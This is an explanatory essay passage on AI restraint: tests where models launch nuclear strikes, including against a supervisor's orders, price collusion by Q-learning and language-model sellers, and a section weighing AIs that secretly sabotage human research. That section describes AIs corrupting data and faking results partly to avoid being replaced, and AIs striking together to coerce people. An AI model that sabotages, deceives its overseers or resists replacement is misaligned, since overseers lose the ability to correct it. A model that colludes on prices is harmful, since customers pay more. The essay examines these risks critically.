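Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a one-off choice in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When their side was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 still launched in every run with an English prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. The prompt told the models to win and did not mention casualties, so the test measures how much restraint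 each model showed without being asked.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested twelve models in 2025 and found that stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. In the tests, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

### When the same ability helps

If everyone accepts the terms and the only problem is the temptation to cheat, conditional commitments help actors show restraint. But while the actors are still arguing over the terms, the ability to commit can make restraint harder, because each has a reason to bind itself first. A pact on AI development would probably involve both problems, so its members should settle who gives up what before they let their systems make binding demands.

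The risk of conflict also depends on who can commit. If only one of two rivals can bind itself, it can take the larger share and the other will yield, which is unfair but avoids conflict. If both can, they may both commit to demanding the larger share and end up in conflict. Giving rivals equal power to commit therefore makes their bargaining fairer but not necessarily safer. Bargaining is safer if each can see the other's commitments before making its own, or if they have already agreed on a tolerable fallback in case their demands are incompatible.

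## Restraint for whose benefit?

Commitments, verification and punishment can help a group restrain itself whether or not its restraint benefits anyone else. Sellers who collude give up the extra sales they could win by undercutting each other, much as fishers who limit their catch give up extra fish, but the sellers' customers pay higher prices as a result.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulates a market with this structure. Four sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit of a product. If each sets the price that is best for itself given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and each earn 0.08 a round. If all four charge 2.05, they each earn 0.20. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

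The sellers face the same temptation as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If they resist it, customers pay 54% more, and the share who buy from none of the sellers rises from 2% to 24%.

### How algorithms learn to punish price cuts

Economists have studied this kind of restraint closely because many firms let software set their prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices all sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates the entry it used:

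new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

Here *α* sets how fast the algorithm learns and *δ* sets how much weight it gives future profits. Because the table's entries depend on recent prices, the algorithm can learn to respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own. The rival then earns less in the following rounds, so it lowers its estimate of what a price cut is worth.

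The punishment doesn't have to last long. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 gains 0.14 in that round. It then loses 0.12 in each later round in which everyone charges the competitive price, so two such rounds more than cancel the gain.

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned to collude without being instructed to and without any way to communicate. They settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one cut its price, the other punished it by lowering its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old price. Prices were lower with more sellers, but collusion was still substantial with three or four.

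High prices alone don't prove collusion. In an older experiment, algorithms that couldn't remember past actions, and so couldn't punish anyone, restricted their output even more than algorithms that could. Calvano and colleagues suspect the algorithms without memory had failed to learn the best strategy. Their own algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which made it doubtful that firms would see the same result in practice.

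### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best field evidence. It studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two of four ways within four weeks, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they responded to rivals' price changes. About a fifth of stations fitted this pattern.

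Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the effect. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that adoption raised margins by about 15%, with a much stronger effect where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad put the average effect at 9%. In two-station markets, it found a 28% rise if both adopted and no change if only one did.

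Where all the stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately by cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour. Neighbouring stations may also have bought the same program, which would make coordination easier.

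### Language models as sellers

Language models reach high prices much faster than Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but each saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for its next round.

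The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other, they mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. An owner could therefore cause near-monopoly pricing with an instruction that looks harmless.

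The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged substantially more. They later found the same overall pattern with the newer GPT-5.2.

Lee tested whether sellers still collude when they use models from different companies. Each model was at its cheapest tier, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Each combination of four sellers played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows how much of the extra profit from full collusion the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive level.

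| Sellers | Average price | Share of the collusive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers charged so much that customers left, which hurt the sellers without helping the customers. Mixing models made little difference on average. Markets with one seller of each model were much more competitive, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, Maymin (2026) suggests that regulators require firms to use diverse pricing algorithms, but the Gemini and Claude result shows that diversity can also strengthen collusion.

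Some of this restraint needed little enforcement. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini cut its own price only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. Prices that stay high because sellers rarely respond to undercutting might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' strict definition, but they cost customers just as much. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to settle at the highest price, and it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. The seller that does most to keep prices high may therefore benefit less than those that follow it, much as members of a voluntary pact can earn less than outsiders.

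Sellers can also restrain themselves by staying out of each other's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models divided several products among themselves without communicating. It also cites research in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

### Does competition depend on hard sums?

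Human cartels often break down because members can't tell who is cheating. Maymin argues that this difficulty keeps markets competitive, and that AI is removing it. When a cartel member's sales fall, another member may have secretly cut its price, or demand may have been weak. If 20 separate factors can each push demand up or down, there are about a million combinations to consider, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

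The argument uses P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P = NP, firms could detect cheating efficiently, and those that cared enough about the future could sustain collusion. If P ≠ NP, Maymin concludes that collusion fails in markets where no efficient method of detecting cheating can do noticeably better than a coin toss on the cases that arise.

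Maymin claims that AI lets firms solve larger cases, though it can't change whether P equals NP. Maymin also claims that even a detector that is right only somewhat more than half the time can sustain partial collusion among patient firms. Maymin argues that most complex markets allow this level of accuracy, but does not test this on a real market.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes every firm can see all prices after each round. A cartel can then agree on fixed prices, and any firm that charges something else has cheated, whatever happened to demand. In Maymin's proof that detection is hard, the firms all charge one common price, and the hard part is finding a state of demand that would explain their sales. The cartel doesn't need to find one to detect cheating. The argument is more plausible where sellers can offer secret discounts.

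The pricing experiments don't settle the matter, because the two to four sellers could all see each other's prices and easily detect undercutting. Maymin also accepts that simple rules, such as matching the industry leader, can keep prices high in simple markets.

Maymin predicts that collusion should be easier in more transparent markets, because cheating is easier to see. This prediction doesn't depend on the theorem. Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, and Clark and Ershov note that this lets algorithms monitor rivals perfectly. Better verification could therefore strengthen a price cartel as well as an arms-control treaty.

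### If AIs obstructed human research

A pact among AI systems not to build stronger AI would also have outsiders, in this case humans. Salib suggests that a few AIs able to improve themselves might not only hold back but also stop humans from making progress. They could corrupt research teams' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or mislead them with false results. They would do this because a successor might be misaligned, and because humans would probably stop running the old models once they had better ones.

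Salib sees a possible benefit in this, because AIs might save people from building something that would destroy them. Obstruction would also work without a treaty, so it would slow even the companies and countries that refused to sign one, which voluntary restraint can't do. If the danger is real and humans can't stop racing, people might be better off if AIs secretly made the research fail.

But the AIs' interests only partly match humans'. A successor that served humans perfectly would still replace the existing AIs, and its goals would differ from theirs. So the existing AIs would have reason to obstruct research on aligning AI with humans too. Humans would then lose the chance to solve alignment first, and the AIs could start building successors once they knew how to make ones that suited them.

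Secret obstruction also prevents people from correcting the AIs' mistakes. If the AIs overestimated the danger of a project, nobody could argue with them, because nobody would know why the project had failed. Researchers who discovered the sabotage would have to doubt everything else the AIs had produced, including safety research. And AIs that can deceive their developers for years to prevent a catastrophe can deceive them for any other purpose. Humans would already have lost control, even if the AIs used their power well at first.

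### Refusing openly

Much of this objection disappears if an AI refuses openly, as Manheim asks it to. Its developer can then ask for its reasons, assign the work to somebody else or retrain the model, so people still make the decision, though they may make the wrong one.

Anthropic drew a similar line in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Claude may object to tasks and decline them as a conscientious objector, but it should not secretly sabotage its work or join other AIs, including its own copies, in unsafe behaviour. Such a document describes a developer's aims, which training may not achieve. In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents joined an attack even though many of them recognised that it was outside their task.

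Open refusal can also become coercive if enough AIs coordinate it. Suppose every copy of the leading models stopped work on the same day and demanded an end to AI research. Nobody would be deceived, but hospitals and power companies that relied on the models might have to give in. An AI that only declines to help build its successor puts much less pressure on people.

### Agreements that humans authorise

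AIs could instead carry out a pact that people have agreed to, for example by monitoring data centres under a treaty. But a pact can harm others even if the people the AIs work for approve of it, as when sellers in a cartel approve of what their pricing agents do. If AI companies told their agents to enforce a joint slowdown, it might reduce the danger but also protect the companies from new competitors. A government can represent some of the people outside such a deal, but not the citizens of other countries.

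Even a well-run slowdown delays whatever benefits safe superintelligence could offer outsiders. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom concludes that a slowdown of more than a few years is generally not in the interests of people alive today. About 0.75% of them die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith puts more weight on future generations, for whom the main drawback of waiting is the risk of some other existential catastrophe, perhaps 0.1% a year. On these rough figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

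Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A pact can therefore benefit humanity as a whole and still be unfair to many people, which is a reason to let others besides the leading companies help write it.

### AI labour for human agreements

AI systems can help with an agreement without being parties to it. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, suggests that they could negotiate, find deals that people had missed, and design ways to make commitments credible and easier to verify. They could also help develop chip-monitoring devices and inspections that protect an honest party's secrets. Sceptics of a slowdown raise the risk to trade secrets as an objection, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

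The best time for this help is what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to be very useful for safety but still unable to disempower humanity. A slowdown at that stage would do more for safety than the same slowdown earlier, because AI could do much of the safety work during the extra time. Carlsmith adds that AI might become useful for coordination before it can do alignment research. But systems in the sweet spot are also close to being dangerous, and may be able to speed up AI development if anyone uses them for that.

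Carlsmith considers restraint an especially political problem, because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so it may benefit less from AI labour than technical research does. Even a thousand AI negotiators with a good treaty couldn't make a government want it. The systems doing this work also have to be trustworthy, because a negotiator trying to avoid being replaced might steer both sides towards a longer pause than either needed.

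### Can training separate restraint from collusion?

Training a model to keep useful agreements may make it better at keeping harmful ones. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini Flash-Lite model were among the most reliable contributors. In Lee's market, the same Claude model and an earlier version of that Gemini model were the most collusive. They used words such as "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of their written plans and insights. Two experiments with a few cheap models can't establish a general link, but both results are what one would expect if these models have a strong habit of holding back when others do.

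Removing the skills that collusion requires would also weaken useful restraint. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high. That rule would be sensible for petrol stations, but an agent that never responded to defection could not enforce a fishing quota or a limit on AI training.

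Developers could instead train models to consider how an agreement would harm people outside it. A pricing agent trained this way might refuse to join a cartel because its customers would pay higher prices. But concern for outsiders could also lead an AI to sabotage research for humanity's sake, so the AI would also have to be committed to acting openly and within its authority. Obedience alone isn't enough either, because an obedient agent will collude if its owner wants it to.

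It would be easier to train models to recognise particular settings, so that they compete on price but cooperate on safety. Some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, an agreement between AI companies to train fewer models could be a safety measure or a way to keep prices high, and the agents might be unable to tell which.

Laws against collusion offer only partial protection because they usually target explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov point out that in most jurisdictions a firm can adopt pricing software on its own without breaking these laws, even if the software learns to keep prices high. A ban on collusion in a model's prompt may not work. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such a ban did not reduce collusion between language-model sellers, while outside enforcement did. Developers who want their models to keep safety agreements but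 not form cartels may therefore need someone to monitor the agreements their models make.
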